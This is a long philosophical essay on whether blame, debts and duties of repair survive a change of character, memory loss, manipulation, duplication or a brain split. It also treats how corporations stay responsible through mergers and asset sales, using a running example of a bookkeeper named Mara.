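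He accuses Clarke of moving from the claim that someone became blameworthy to the claim that she remains so. A bear with sharp claws is a fitting object of fear, but it stops being one if it loses its claws, teeth and limbs. Anyone who thinks blame works differently needs to explain why.

In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, Clarke answers that Matheson left out the argument's first premise, that guilt is permanent. A thief can't truly say "I was guilty of that theft, but now I'm not guilty of it." Since Matheson treats "guilty" and "blameworthy" as synonyms, he should either accept that blameworthiness is permanent too or explain how guilt could end.

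Clarke seems right about the word "guilty", but by his own account blame is more than a judgment about someone's record. He needs to show that a person with a permanent record is also permanently worthy of having it held against her. Matheson raises a harder question for him, which is what anyone could still fittingly hold against the redeemed thief. She has made all the amends she owed, so nobody can demand more. She is trustworthy again and worth having hopes for, so distrust and disappointment don't fit her either. If these milder attitudes are mistaken, indignation can hardly be correct. The remaining thought is that she did wrong but has put it right, which people say to a friend to stop her from blaming herself.

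Clarke concedes that the challenge is forceful, but suggests that someone who hasn't yet confronted the thief could still blame them. Suppose the owner of the café where Mara works at weekends learns about the cover-up only after she has fully made up for it. He intends to tell her what he thinks of what she did, and he can't treat her as he did before until he has. Clarke would say that the owner still holds it against her and need not be mistaken in doing so. Clarke adds that it is enough that someone could be in this position, even if nobody is.

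The café owner's reaction is understandable and may well be fitting. But it only modestly supports the idea that Mara is exactly as blameworthy as she was on the day of the cover-up, because he wants a conversation with her, and that might settle the matter in an afternoon.

Clarke has a better objection about forgiveness. If the thief's reform has ended her blameworthiness, there seems to be nothing left for her victim to forgive. Matheson suggests that forgiveness itself might end her blameworthiness, but then one victim would have a great deal of power, since their forgiveness would make everyone else's blame unfitting. Matheson alternatively suggests that forgiving acknowledges a change that has already taken place. Clarke thinks that someone who stops blaming for that reason is correcting an error rather than forgiving.

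Matheson, discussing blame for the dead, says that people can think back to Hitler and blame him as he was then. If that works, it would also let Mara's colleague blame the woman who kept silent without blaming the woman she has become. Clarke objects that there are not two people to choose between. But someone can be ashamed of how he behaved at school without being ashamed of how he behaves now, so Matheson's distinction isn't obviously empty.

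None of the three Maras has yet done what Matheson's thief did, since the repayments are unfinished and the colleague's reputation is still damaged. The reformed Mara is closest. The injured Mara could also repay the money and apologize, but an accident changed her values, whereas the thief changed her values herself. The amnesiac Mara could repay every cent without having changed her character. Matheson also argues only about minor wrongs, and Mara's colleague might not think three months of suspicion was minor.

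### Getting what one deserves

Clarke also criticizes philosophers who tie blameworthiness to deserved suffering. Andreas Carlsson, for example, holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, so a person stops being blameworthy once she has felt all the guilt she deserves. In *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli (2026) develops a related view that replaces guilt with moral harm, which is a setback to a person's interests that someone brings about because she deserves it. He holds that a person is blameworthy for a wrong if and only if she deserves moral harm for it. Her blameworthiness shrinks as she receives this harm and ends when she has received it all.

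A person can be harmed in this sense without feeling hurt. Fazeli imagines a man who criticizes a fellow member of his book club behind her back because she has kept his book for a year. If the others believe him and her reputation suffers, he has blamed her, even if she never finds out. If they laugh off the criticism, he has only tried to blame her.

Suppose the owner takes the accounts away from Mara for six months and tells the staff why, and that this is all the harm she deserves. On Fazeli's view, she is then no longer blameworthy, whichever version of Mara she is. Her current values and memories seem to matter only if they affect how much deserved harm she receives. The blow to the injured Mara's head harmed her far more than losing the accounts would, but it does not reduce her blameworthiness, because nobody inflicted it on her for the cover-up.

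Fazeli's view can explain blame of the dead better than Khoury and Matheson's can. He argues that people still have interests after death, so a wrongdoer who dies before receiving the harm she deserves stays blameworthy. Damage to her reputation can then reduce her blameworthiness even after her death.

It is less convincing about the amnesiac Mara. After six months without the accounts, she would be free of blame, though she still cares more about looking infallible than about being honest. Fazeli could say that her colleague may criticize her for who she is without still blaming her for what she did. But if the owner had been too kind to penalize the reformed Mara, she would still be fully blameworthy while the amnesiac Mara was not, and Mara's colleague would probably find that the wrong way round.

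Treating blame as something a person can use up also raises a problem. As Clarke points out, nobody thinks that Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, became less praiseworthy the more she enjoyed being praised. Praise and blame differ in other ways, so this doesn't refute Fazeli, but he needs to explain why only blame can be used up.

### Forgetting the crime

Unlike Locke's account, none of these requires a wrongdoer to remember what she did. American judges faced a related question in the case of Vernon Madison, who was on death row in Alabama for killing a police officer in 1985. After a series of strokes, he had vascular dementia, and his lawyers said he could no longer remember the crime.

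In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment doesn't forbid executing a prisoner merely because he can't remember his crime. The test is whether he can rationally understand why the state wants to execute him. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people can understand the Civil War without remembering it, and that someone who has blacked out his own crime can likewise learn what he did and see why the state would punish him for it.

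But the Court also held that dementia, like psychotic delusions, can deprive a prisoner of this understanding, and that memory loss may be part of the evidence that it has. It sent the case back to the state court because it wasn't sure that its judges had recognized this.

By this standard, Mara's amnesia would not protect her from a penalty, because she can read the ledger, listen to her colleague, and understand why the owner no longer lets her do the accounts. She could not understand this if she had the mind of a two-year-old. However, a person can understand a punishment without deserving it, as an innocent prisoner can. Leon at 530 could read about the massacre in a history book and understand why the islanders' descendants wanted to punish him. He would pass the Court's test, though Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer to blame.

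Psychologists and philosophers have also tested what people think about punishing someone who has changed. Khoury cites work by Hannah Tierney and colleagues (2014) and by Christian Mott (2018), whose *Statutes of Limitations and Personal Identity* concerns laws that bar prosecution after a certain time. According to Khoury, this research shows that people's judgments about deserved punishment and moral criticism vary with how psychologically connected they think the offender is to his earlier self.

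This suggests that Khoury's view has some basis outside philosophy. Clarke can accept most of it, though, since he never claimed that the guilty deserve punishment forever. A juror who wants a lighter sentence for an old man because he has changed since his youth may still blame him for the crime.

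## Whether the right structure is enough without the right history

The injured Mara and the reformed Mara have the same values, so on Khoury's view they are equally blameworthy for the cover-up. Structuralists go further and hold that an agent's history never matters in itself. They think anything that now has the right commitments, revises them for reasons and has fairly stable values is a responsible agent, however it came to be that way. Historicists disagree, because they think the way an agent acquired its values can matter in itself.

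The structuralist claim could be about an agent's responsibility for what it does from now on or about its responsibility for past actions. An agent could be fully responsible for a lie it tells today but not at all responsible for one told last year.

### Values that somebody else installed

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two colleagues, Ann, who cares about little except philosophy, and Beth, a philosopher with many interests. Their dean wants Beth to publish as much as Ann, so, without telling Beth, he has brainwashers replace her values with Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work all day, and when she reflects on this eagerness, she approves of it. Her outlook no longer differs from Ann's, but Mele thinks that only Ann governs her own life.

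In *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, Miller adapts Mele's later cases, which involve wrongdoing. Jason is a kind young man who has devoted his life to charity. One night, neuroscientists sneak into his room, install a new set of values, and remove any old ones that conflict with them. They leave his memories alone. In the morning, Jason is surprised to find he no longer cares about people in need. He now thinks the world would be better without such "weaklings", and supposes he has finally seen the truth about them. For a year, nothing he could think or experience would change his mind.

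Miller argues against Angela Smith, who holds that a person is blameworthy for an attitude if she is answerable for it and it violates a moral norm. Smith's view can handle simpler kinds of manipulation. If a hypnotist plants an urge in someone, the urge has no connection to his own judgments, so it makes no sense to ask him to defend it. But Jason's hostility reflects his judgments. Those judgments support one another, and he would give them up if he saw a good enough reason, though for a year he can't see any reason as good enough. He seems to meet Smith's conditions, yet Miller thinks it would be inappropriate to resent him.

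The important difference between Jason and Kate, in Miller's example, seems to be how they got their values. Kate believes so firmly in helping people in need that no amount of reflection could change her mind, and her belief still counts in her favor. Jason can't change his values either, but if that doesn't matter for Kate, it is hard to see why it should excuse him, unless blame requires more freedom than praise does.

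John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two of the historicists Miller mentions, explain such differences in terms of ownership. They require an action to come from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see that her choices have effects in the world and accept that other people can fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also base this view of herself on evidence, a condition that is meant to stop a manipulator from implanting the view. Most people come to take responsibility in this way as children. Mara learned that pushing her brother made him cry and made her parents angry, and she came to accept that they could fairly blame her for it.

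Jason took responsibility for his old way of thinking in childhood, but on the first morning he has not yet done so for the new one. He could soon notice that his insults hurt people, hear their complaints, and agree that the insults were his doing. If that is enough for taking responsibility, the ownership condition exempts him for only a few weeks.

Miller raises a similar problem for the idea that Jason's new values could become his own by being stable. In another version of the case, the neuroscientists make him unable to give up those values for fifteen years. His thoughts and actions form a consistent pattern throughout, but he is never more able to reject the values than he was on the first day. Miller sees no reason why the passage of time should make him blameworthy.

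Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, bases ownership on structure rather than history. An agent owns a mental state if and only if the state is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. A stray urge would fail this condition, but the states the neuroscientists gave Jason would meet it because they form a coherent set. His memories of caring about the poor fit badly with that set, but religious converts have similar memories, and we still regard their new beliefs as their own.

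### Frankfurt's reply and its price

Harry Frankfurt accepts the conclusion that Miller rejects. In a 2002 passage that Miller quotes, he says that a manipulator may give someone a new character, and that the person is then morally responsible for what that character leads him to do. Frankfurt holds that everyone is "inevitably fashioned and sustained" by circumstances outside their control, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's plan. On his view, responsibility depends on whether someone identifies with the motives he acts on, and Jason does.

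The philosopher Michael McKenna has tried to make this easier to accept. People may hesitate to blame Jason because blame seems to ignore what the neuroscientists did to him, but one can hold him responsible and still say that they seriously wronged him. One can also hold him responsible for having his new values but not for acquiring them. Still, McKenna grants that some agents like Jason at least seem not to be responsible, and he remains undecided.

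Frankfurt's comparison with natural forces seriously challenges historicists. Robert Harris, whose parents abused him from a very young age, grew up to commit a brutal murder without hesitating. Miller finds it easy to call Harris a bad person but hard to call him blameworthy. If a terrible childhood can excuse someone in the same way as the neuroscientists' visit, the excuse may cover many cruel people. Smith objects that calling someone bad but not blameworthy denies his status as a moral agent.

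One way to limit the excuse is to look at who caused the change. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. The main rival views focus on whether the change bypassed the agent's own reasoning. Suppose the blow to Mara's head came from a falling shelf and made her ruthless, and she then stole from the till. No one manipulated her, but the change still bypassed her reasoning. It is hard to believe that the theft would be any more her fault than if a neuroscientist had changed her in the same way, and this favors the bypassing views.

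Murray and Lombrozo replicated earlier findings that people hold an agent less responsible if someone else manipulated him, and ran six more experiments to find out which features of manipulation produce this effect. So people other than philosophers share the reluctance to blame Jason, though it could have more than one source.

Khoury offers a different explanation in *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility*. He argues that the conditions for responsibility after an act can explain the intuition that manipulated agents are not responsible, so the intuition doesn't straightforwardly tell us whether they are responsible when they act. Jason has lost the attitudes that led him to help people, so on Khoury's theory he deserves less credit for his earlier good works, and less blame for any earlier wrongs that came from attitudes he has lost. If the neuroscientists later restored his old values,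 the restored Jason would not be blameworthy for the cruelty in between. But he could still be responsible for an insult at the moment he utters it.

This explanation works very well for the restored Jason. It is less convincing for his first morning, because many people would hesitate to resent him even while he held the implanted values. Khoury could say these people are still thinking of the charity worker, but they might reply that they are thinking of what someone has just done to the man in front of them.

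### An agent with no past

Historicists also face a difficult case. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant assembles, by pure chance, a woman exactly like Mara on the day after her promise, when Mara still cared more about looking infallible than about being honest. In her first hour, the new woman, Vera, knocks over a parked scooter and tells its owner that a passing boy did it.

A structuralist would say that Vera is to blame for the lie because she knew it was a lie, could have told the truth, and can explain why she didn't. Fischer and Ravizza's condition seems to excuse her, because she never learned that others could fairly blame her. She appears to remember learning it as a child, but she had no childhood, and an hour is not long enough to learn it. The boy's parents would probably not accept that excuse.

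A historicist could require only that an agent lack the wrong kind of past. Vera passes this test, since she had no earlier values for the accident to override. But suppose another accident produced an exact duplicate of Jason on his first morning. If both men insulted the same beggar in the same words and for the same reasons, then on this view the duplicate would be blameworthy and Jason would not. A historicist could point out that the neuroscientists destroyed the standpoint from which Jason would have rejected his new values. That certainly wronged Jason, but McKenna's structuralist can accept this and still blame him for the insult.

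Somebody might also have built Vera to tell that lie, which philosophers call an original-design case. Miller notes that Jason's case would be similar if the man who woke up were a different person from the man who went to bed. Many people who would excuse Jason would also want to excuse Vera if she were designed this way, but a rule that only forbids overriding earlier values doesn't excuse her.

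I think the structuralist has the stronger case on answerability. We can sensibly ask both Jason and Vera why they did what they did, and their answers would express what they now think. Blaming Jason is harder to accept, mainly because he has had no real chance to question his new values. Franklin-Hall's condition for answerability suggests a compromise in which people can answer for values they didn't choose once they have been able to examine them. Vera could do so within days, but Jason can't for a year. Kate can't seriously question her values either. If she still deserves credit, it may be because she reached them through her own experience, in which case history would still matter for her.

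### A duplicate with someone else's record

Vera also seems to remember altering the ledger. She intends to pay the workshop's owner 1,000 euros a month, and she still has the attitudes that led to the cover-up. If having Mara's structure were enough to inherit her past, Mara and Vera would each owe the owner 12,000 euros, and he could claim 24,000 for a loss of 12,000. But Vera never promised him anything. If she paid the first instalment before finding out where she came from, she could fairly ask for it back.

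She is not to blame for the cover-up either. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, considers a similar case. Angela and Barbara live exactly similar lives until one New Year's Eve, when Angela commits a murder while Barbara watches a sunset. A machine then alters Barbara's mind so that from the inside it is just like Angela's, including the apparent memory of the murder. Pummer supposes that Angela deserves twenty years of punishment and thinks Barbara deserves none. His reason is that Barbara's guilty state of mind has the wrong cause. He doesn't appeal to her being a different person from Angela, because he doesn't think desert requires identity.

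In *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, Khoury holds that a later desire is connected to an earlier one only if the two are similar and appropriately causally related. Vera's wish to look infallible is just like Mara's, but Mara's did not cause it. Her colleague could criticize Vera for an outlook that would let an innocent man bear the suspicion, but he could not fittingly blame her for the three months he actually spent under it.

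She also doesn't have to repair the harm, since she didn't cause it or benefit from it. She might still apologize to him, and it would be kind of him to explain that she has nothing to apologize for.

### Two successors and one debt

Now suppose Mara herself divides. The day after her promise, surgeons transplant each half of her brain into a new body. Lena gets the left half and Rita gets the right. Each half can do everything the whole brain did, so both women wake up with Mara's memories, values and intentions. They can't both be Mara, because they are two different women, and nothing favors one over the other, so on Parfit's psychological criterion neither is Mara.

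If responsibility required identity, nobody would now owe the 12,000 euros and nobody would be to blame. Khoury finds this hard to accept in a similar case, in which a bank robber, Bonnie, divides to confuse the police. If surgeons had thrown away one half of her brain, the person with the other half would clearly be blameworthy. It is hard to see how the existence of somebody else, in another body, could free that person from blame.

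Pummer shows that this reasoning has a surprising consequence for punishment. Suppose Mara deserves to lose the workshop's accounts for six months. His argument would then go like this:

1. If only the left half of her brain had survived, Lena would deserve the six months.
2. The mere existence of Rita can't change what Lena deserves. So Lena deserves six months even though Rita survived too.
3. The same reasoning applies to Rita.
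4. Together they deserve twelve months, although nobody has done anything else wrong.

Giving each woman three months would avoid the conclusion, but Lena would then deserve less simply because Rita was lucky enough to survive, which Pummer finds implausible. If division instead doubles the total, ten rounds in which every woman divides would produce 1,024 women. At six months each, they would together deserve 512 years of punishment for one cover-up.

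Pummer also warns that the doubling view may have implausible results if people can merge. Adapting his examples, suppose Angela deserves 20 years and Barbara, who here has committed a less serious murder, deserves 15. If a merged person deserves the average of what the original people deserved, which is one option he considers, the woman who results from merging them deserves 17.5 years. But if Angela first divides into four people who each deserve 20 years, and all four then merge with Barbara, the resulting woman deserves 19 years. Dividing before merging adds a year and a half to what she deserves, even though no one has done anything else wrong.

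The problem is less serious for blame than for punishment. Mara's colleague could resent both Lena and Rita without being unfair to either, because each still has the attitudes that led to the cover-up. It would be strange to resent one of them only half as much because the other exists. The problem is more serious for Fazeli, who ties blameworthiness to an amount of harm that someone deserves, because he would have to say whether surgery can increase that amount.

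Debts work differently, because the owner's claim is to a fixed sum. Lena and Rita owe him one debt of 12,000 euros, and it ends when he has the full amount, whoever pays it. The fairest arrangement is what the law calls joint and several liability, which lets him ask either woman for the whole sum. If Lena pays 8,000 and Rita pays 4,000, Lena can ask Rita for 2,000 so that each has paid half. If they instead owed him 6,000 each, and Rita went abroad and couldn't be found, he would get back only half of what he lost, although he could have claimed all of it from Lena if Rita had never existed.

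Repair includes both kinds of obligation. The colleague's name needs clearing only once, so if Lena persuades everyone at the workshop that he was innocent, Rita no longer has to. But Lena can't apologize for Rita, because an apology from Lena doesn't show that Rita regrets anything.

If Rita comes to value honesty after the operation and Lena does not, then on Khoury's view only Rita becomes less blameworthy for the cover-up, though both still owe the money. If Lena tells a new lie, Rita is not to blame for it, because Rita is Mara's successor, not Lena's. The case would be more complicated if Mara had planned the lie before the operation. Pummer suggests, about a similar case, that someone in Rita's position might deserve punishment for Mara's intention, but that Lena's carrying it out would not change how much.

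### Owning an action without being its author

David Shoemaker's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses cases like these to question the slogan that responsibility presupposes identity. The slogan is usually defended on the grounds that people can be responsible only for their own actions. A father held responsible when his son steals something may seem to be an exception, but he is answerable for supervising his son badly, not for the theft. Shoemaker argues that an action can be someone's own, in the sense that matters for responsibility, even if she is not identical to the person who performed it.

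He considers what could make an action someone's own and finds problems with each of the main accounts of identity:

- Memory is not sufficient, even leaving aside the acts that people have forgotten. Copying a thief's memory into someone else's brain would not make the theft hers.
- A continuing body is not sufficient either. Suppose an immoral man named Johann enters a fugue state and becomes Sebastian, who has a completely different mind. It is hard to believe that Sebastian owns what Johann did.
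- Nor is psychological continuity. If a tumor turned Johann into Sebastian gradually, their minds would be continuous, but Sebastian still wouldn't seem to own Johann's actions. It may not be necessary either, since a brain injury could break the continuity but leave intact a central part of the character from which an earlier act came.

If one person divides into two, both successors seem to own the original person's crime, but neither is identical to the criminal. Shoemaker concludes that responsibility requires ownership rather than identity. He doesn't give a complete account of ownership in the article, but he points to work by Frankfurt, Watson, Smith and others on which motives belong to an agent.

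Four-dimensionalists reply that identity can be saved. They think people are spread out in time much as roads are spread out in space, and two roads can share a stretch before they separate. On this view, Lena and Rita both existed before the operation and shared those years. Each altered the ledger, so each can be responsible for her own act.

As Shoemaker points out, this makes the number of people at the ledger depend on what happened later. If Mara had decided against the operation on the way to the hospital, only one woman would have been at the ledger. It is also unclear whom "I" referred to when she promised, "I will repay you." If two women made that promise, a four-dimensionalist has to explain why the owner didn't acquire two claims to 12,000 euros. Shoemaker also asks why, if Lena and Rita are each responsible for Mara's actions because they are unified with her, they aren't responsible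 for each other's actions after the operation.

In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) opposes Shoemaker on different grounds, arguing that any account of identity over time has ethical implications. But Shoemaker could accept that identity has some ethical importance and still deny that responsibility for a past act requires identity.

More seriously, giving up the identity requirement could make it too easy to own somebody else's wrongs. Suppose Mara trained an apprentice, who learned from her that a bookkeeper must never seem to make mistakes. His attitude is like hers, and hers helped to cause it, but he is not to blame for the cover-up. An identity requirement would exclude him. Without one, Shoemaker and Khoury need to explain why surgery can pass on ownership of a wrong but teaching can't. Khoury doubts that individuals can inherit blame from a group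 by sharing its attitudes, because their blameworthiness would then depend too much on luck.

### The links a structural account needs

To exclude both Vera and the apprentice, a structuralist has to add a causal condition for blame. The attitudes behind the wrong must themselves persist in the later agent, as Mara's do in Lena and Rita. It isn't enough for the later agent to have similar attitudes by chance or to have learned them from the wrongdoer.

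A debt requires a link to the promise, but no attitude has to survive. The debtor is usually the person who made the promise. The debt can also pass to two successors through an operation, or to someone else by agreement, as when Mara's brother takes over her remaining instalments. A duty to repair requires a link to the harm, which could come from having caused it, succeeding the person who caused it, or having benefited from it.

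Deliberate copies, including copies of AI systems, are harder to classify. Suppose a machine scanned Mara's brain and built a new woman from the data. Unlike Vera, this woman would want to look infallible because Mara did, which could make her a successor like Lena. But even if the machine had scanned Angela's brain to get the pattern it imposed on Barbara, Barbara would still have spent the evening of the murder watching the sunset. The difference may be that Barbara already had a life and a record of her own, whereas the new woman would have only what she got from Mara.

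## How corporations stay responsible while their members change

Companies routinely divide and merge, which people do only in thought experiments, and they still owe their debts after replacing their staff. Suppose the owner of Mara's workshop turns it into a company, sells his shares and retires. If the company has a 25-year bank loan, it will still owe the instalments after everyone who worked there at the start has left. It has no body, and no memory apart from its files and what its staff happen to remember, so its obligations must depend on something else.

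Some philosophers think a group lasts only as long as it has the same members, in which case the workshop became a different group when its first carpenter left. Others think it lasts by keeping the same structure. Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, argues that defenders of the structural view can accept that some changes of membership matter, and that they don't have to treat the structure as rigid.

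### When an employee's act is the company's

In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Peter French held that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organizational chart, which sets out the company's positions and who has authority over whom. The other is a set of rules, including procedures and policies, for recognizing which decisions by individuals count as the corporation's own.

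Suppose the workshop company requires its three directors to approve any purchase over 10,000 euros and has a policy of buying only certified timber. If the directors approve an order for certified oak and the manager signs it, the company has bought the oak. If the manager uses the company's account to order himself a sports car, he has ignored both the procedure and the policy, so on French's account the company did not decide to buy a car, though a court might still make the company pay the dealer.

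A company's organizational chart lists positions rather than people, so the structure can survive after everyone who fills them has left. French concluded that corporations can have intentions and are moral persons. Critics object that real decisions often don't follow the chart. If the manager and one director settle everything over lunch and the other directors just sign, the official structure explains little of what the company does. French could count the lunches as the company's real procedure, but then it becomes harder to distinguish a corporate decision from a private plan by two people who have taken over the company.

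### Three directors and an inconsistent board

French's rules identify the company's decisions, but those decisions might still be only a count of the directors' opinions. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that a group that only counts opinions can contradict itself. He starts from a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

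Suppose Mara's colleague asks the company to compensate him for the three months he spent under suspicion. The directors, Ines, Tomas and Hugo, agree that it should pay if and only if the suspicion harmed him and the company was careless in suspecting him. They then vote in the same pattern as the judges in one of Pettit's examples:

| | Did it harm him? | Was the company careless? | Should it pay? |
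|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | No | No |
| Tomas | No | Yes | No |
| Hugo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but majority voting gives the board an inconsistent position, that both conditions for payment are true and that the company shouldn't pay.

The board could count only the votes in the last column and refuse to pay, but it could not then explain the refusal coherently to the colleague. It could instead count the votes on the two conditions and decide whether to pay by what follows from them, so that the company pays although two of its three directors are against it. Or it could keep the refusal and withdraw one of its other findings, for example that the company was careless.

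A cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining individual judgments on connected issues like these can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It settles each issue only from the votes on that issue, and by the same rule for every issue.
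- It always produces consistent and complete judgments for the group.

Deciding by the votes on the two conditions violates the third requirement, because the directors' votes on payment don't count.

In another of Pettit's examples, three worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each of them doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But they accept each condition by two votes to one. If the group reasons from those majority votes, it is committed to a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

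### Standing by earlier decisions

The same problem arises when a group makes decisions months apart. Pettit imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and decides in June to spend more on defense. In September, a majority of its members might also favor spending more on everything else, even if no member holds inconsistent views. The party can let its earlier decisions settle the new question, or it can openly revoke one of them. But if it revoked commitments whenever they became inconvenient, nobody would take it seriously.

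A group that handles such conflicts well therefore has both commitments and a way of revising them. Suppose the workshop's board decides to pay, and the company promises the colleague 6,000 euros. Ines and Hugo then leave, and their successors find old emails suggesting that the company had good grounds for its suspicion. The new board can revise the finding of carelessness and explain why. But that doesn't cancel the promise, because only the colleague can release the company from it. If a burglar had rewritten the minutes instead, the record would have changed without any reasoning by the company, much as a blow to the head changed the injured Mara's values.

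Pettit thinks groups that keep their own judgments consistent are persons in a limited sense, because others can hold them to what they have said. By contrast, polls may show that most people want lower taxes and higher spending, but nobody can fairly accuse the general public of breaking its word. Pettit concedes that group persons are "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic", with no perception or memory of their own, and that they take positions only on matters related to their purpose.

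Members can also manipulate the procedure. If Ines thinks the suspicion harmed the colleague but doesn't want to pay him, she can vote "no" on harm. Her vote changes the majority on that question, so by its own reasoning the company owes him nothing. Her strategy seems to explain this outcome better than anything about the company's mind does. But the company is now committed to the claim that he suffered no harm. If it later asks an insurer to cover that harm, it will have to explain the contradiction, whatever Ines intended.

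### Buying a company or just its assets

A merger transfers all of a company's debts and claims at once, whereas a debtor can delegate a single debt and a creditor can assign a single claim. If the workshop company merges with a rival, the combined company owes everything the two companies owed. Delaware's statute lets creditors enforce those debts as if the combined company had taken them on itself.

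If the rival buys only the workshop's assets, such as its machines, timber and brand, the general rule in the United States is that it doesn't take on the debts. Law Journal Newsletters (2006) lists four traditional exceptions, which would apply to the 6,000 euros roughly as follows:

| Exception | How the buyer could come to owe the colleague |
|---|---|
| Express or implied assumption | The buyer agrees to take over the workshop's debts |
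| De facto merger | The workshop's shareholders receive shares in the buyer, the workshop dissolves, and the same staff carry on in the same building |
| Mere continuation | The workshop's owners set up a new company, sell it everything and continue as before |
| Fraud | The workshop sells its assets to keep them out of the colleague's reach |

The Indiana Supreme Court considered two of these exceptions in 2021. According to Justia's *New Nello Operating Co., Inc. v. CompressAir*, the trial court had ruled for CompressAir, which wanted to hold New Nello liable after an acquisition of assets. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that both a de facto merger and a mere continuation require continuity of ownership, so carrying on the same business isn't enough if the owners are different.

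Several other jurisdictions have added exceptions that depend more on how the buyer operates after the purchase. The same sale could therefore give the colleague a claim against the buyer in one state but not in another. The companies' history would be the same in both states, so the courts can't simply be reporting whether the seller has survived as the buyer.

A debtor company can also have two successors, as Mara did when she divided into Lena and Rita. In *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability in U.S. Distressed Asset Purchase Transactions*, West describes how two buyers acquired the assets of Hunter Boot USA, but neither took over its lease. The landlord sued both for all the unpaid rent. An appeals court let the case go to trial on the theory that the buyers were a mere continuation of the seller.

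### When a company inherits a crime

Under American criminal law, a company that emerges from a merger or a split is liable for the crimes of the companies it came from, as Diamantis (2019) explains in *Successor Identity*. New owners, new managers and better controls don't remove the liability, though they may persuade a prosecutor to be lenient. Courts once held that dissolving a company ended its criminal liability, just as death ends a person's, but courts and legislatures later borrowed stricter rules from civil law. France's highest court has also reversed its position on successor liability, according to *French Supreme Court Reverses on Successor Liability* in Today's General Counsel.

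The risk of inheriting criminal liability can deter buyers. Jennings points out in *The Market for Corporate Criminals* that buyers can negotiate for the seller to cover an inherited debt, but not an inherited criminal punishment. Prosecutors sometimes soften the rule that buyers inherit liability. According to Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind*, the US Department of Justice told Halliburton that acquiring a company would not in itself make it liable for that company's past bribery, provided that it identified any misconduct promptly and engaged with the department.

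Diamantis wants to replace the automatic rule. He defines a company's "criminal identity" as the organizational features that encouraged, enabled or tolerated its crime, or that failed to prevent or detect it. A court would identify these features and punish the successor only if it had inherited them.

He illustrates this with an invented bank, Fells Wargo, whose staff open false accounts in customers' names. The bank sells its wealth-management division to another bank, renames itself Fells Wargo Re-Established and forces out its chief executive. Investigators find that the cause was a sales culture in which retail staff had to open eight accounts for every customer or risk losing their jobs. Neither the new name nor the chief executive's departure is likely to have changed that culture, so the renamed bank is still liable. Replacing the staff wouldn't usually change it either, because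 new employees tend to adapt to the company they join. The bank that bought the wealth-management division is not liable, provided the sales culture never spread to that division.

This is close to Khoury's view that a changed wrongdoer remains blameworthy only if the attitudes behind the act persist. But Khoury says that the wrongdoer is still the same person, only less blameworthy, whereas Diamantis says that the successor no longer has the criminal's identity. Diamantis also accepts that a company could be identical to its predecessor for the purposes of contract law but not criminal law. Numerical identity can't vary with the branch of law, so his test seems to be about when punishment still fits a company, not whether the company still exists.

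He supports the test with a 2017 study by De Freitas and colleagues about a fictional school in Nazi Germany. Participants were more likely to call it a different school after it replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary subjects than after its administrators changed. But as in the studies of Phineas Gage, participants may only have meant that the school had changed a great deal.

### Reforming to escape punishment

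Under Diamantis's rule, a company could commit a crime, keep the profits, and then escape punishment by reforming itself. He replies that a company could rarely do this twice, because one that had really reformed would no longer be disposed to commit such crimes. If its executives still wanted to exploit the rule, the reform would probably not be genuine. Restitution to victims would still be due, and prosecutors could still pursue the individuals involved.

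Courts could also make liability a matter of degree. In one of his examples, a bank fails to report large cash transactions because of three defects: poor training, branches that don't share information, and compliance staff who take money laundering lightly. Suppose the fine would have been 9 million dollars. If the bank fixes two of the defects before it merges, a strictly proportional rule would leave its successor with a fine of 3 million.

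These replies deal with a single company better than with an investor who owns ten. The investor could let each company break the law once, take out the profits and then pay for a thorough reform. None of the companies would offend again, but the investor could profit from ten crimes. Restitution wouldn't prevent this if some of the crimes went undetected or had no victim who could claim the money back. Prosecutors could charge the investor, but only if they could prove what the investor had arranged.

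Diamantis accepts some loss of deterrence because the current rule has drawbacks too. A company that investigates itself risks exposing a crime for which it can be punished even if it reforms, so it may choose not to investigate. A careful buyer of a company can also be punished for a crime it knew nothing about and couldn't have prevented.

### Whether a company itself can be to blame

Many people doubt that a company itself can be blamed, apart from the people in it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that groups have beliefs and intentions only metaphorically. On his view, when people say that the working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that all or most workers are. Pettit's worker-owners are a counterexample, since their group is committed to a sacrifice that every member voted against. Someone who shares Quinton's doubts could say that the three owners have simply followed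 a rule. Pettit agrees that the group's judgments can't change unless something about its members changes, and denies only that those judgments must match the members' own.

The colleague can ask the company why it suspected him, and the board can investigate, answer him and change how the company handles such cases. That seems enough to make the company answerable, even though people have to speak for it. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler, whom Diamantis quotes, thinks that blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen, but nobody can ask those objects for their reasons.

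Blame is harder to defend. Andreas Carlsson holds that being blameworthy means deserving to feel guilty. If he is right, a company can't be blameworthy, because it feels no guilt. Fining a company also takes money from shareholders and may lead to employees losing their jobs, though most of them did nothing wrong. The colleague might still reasonably resent the company for how it treated him, and he can do so without excusing any director who treated him badly.

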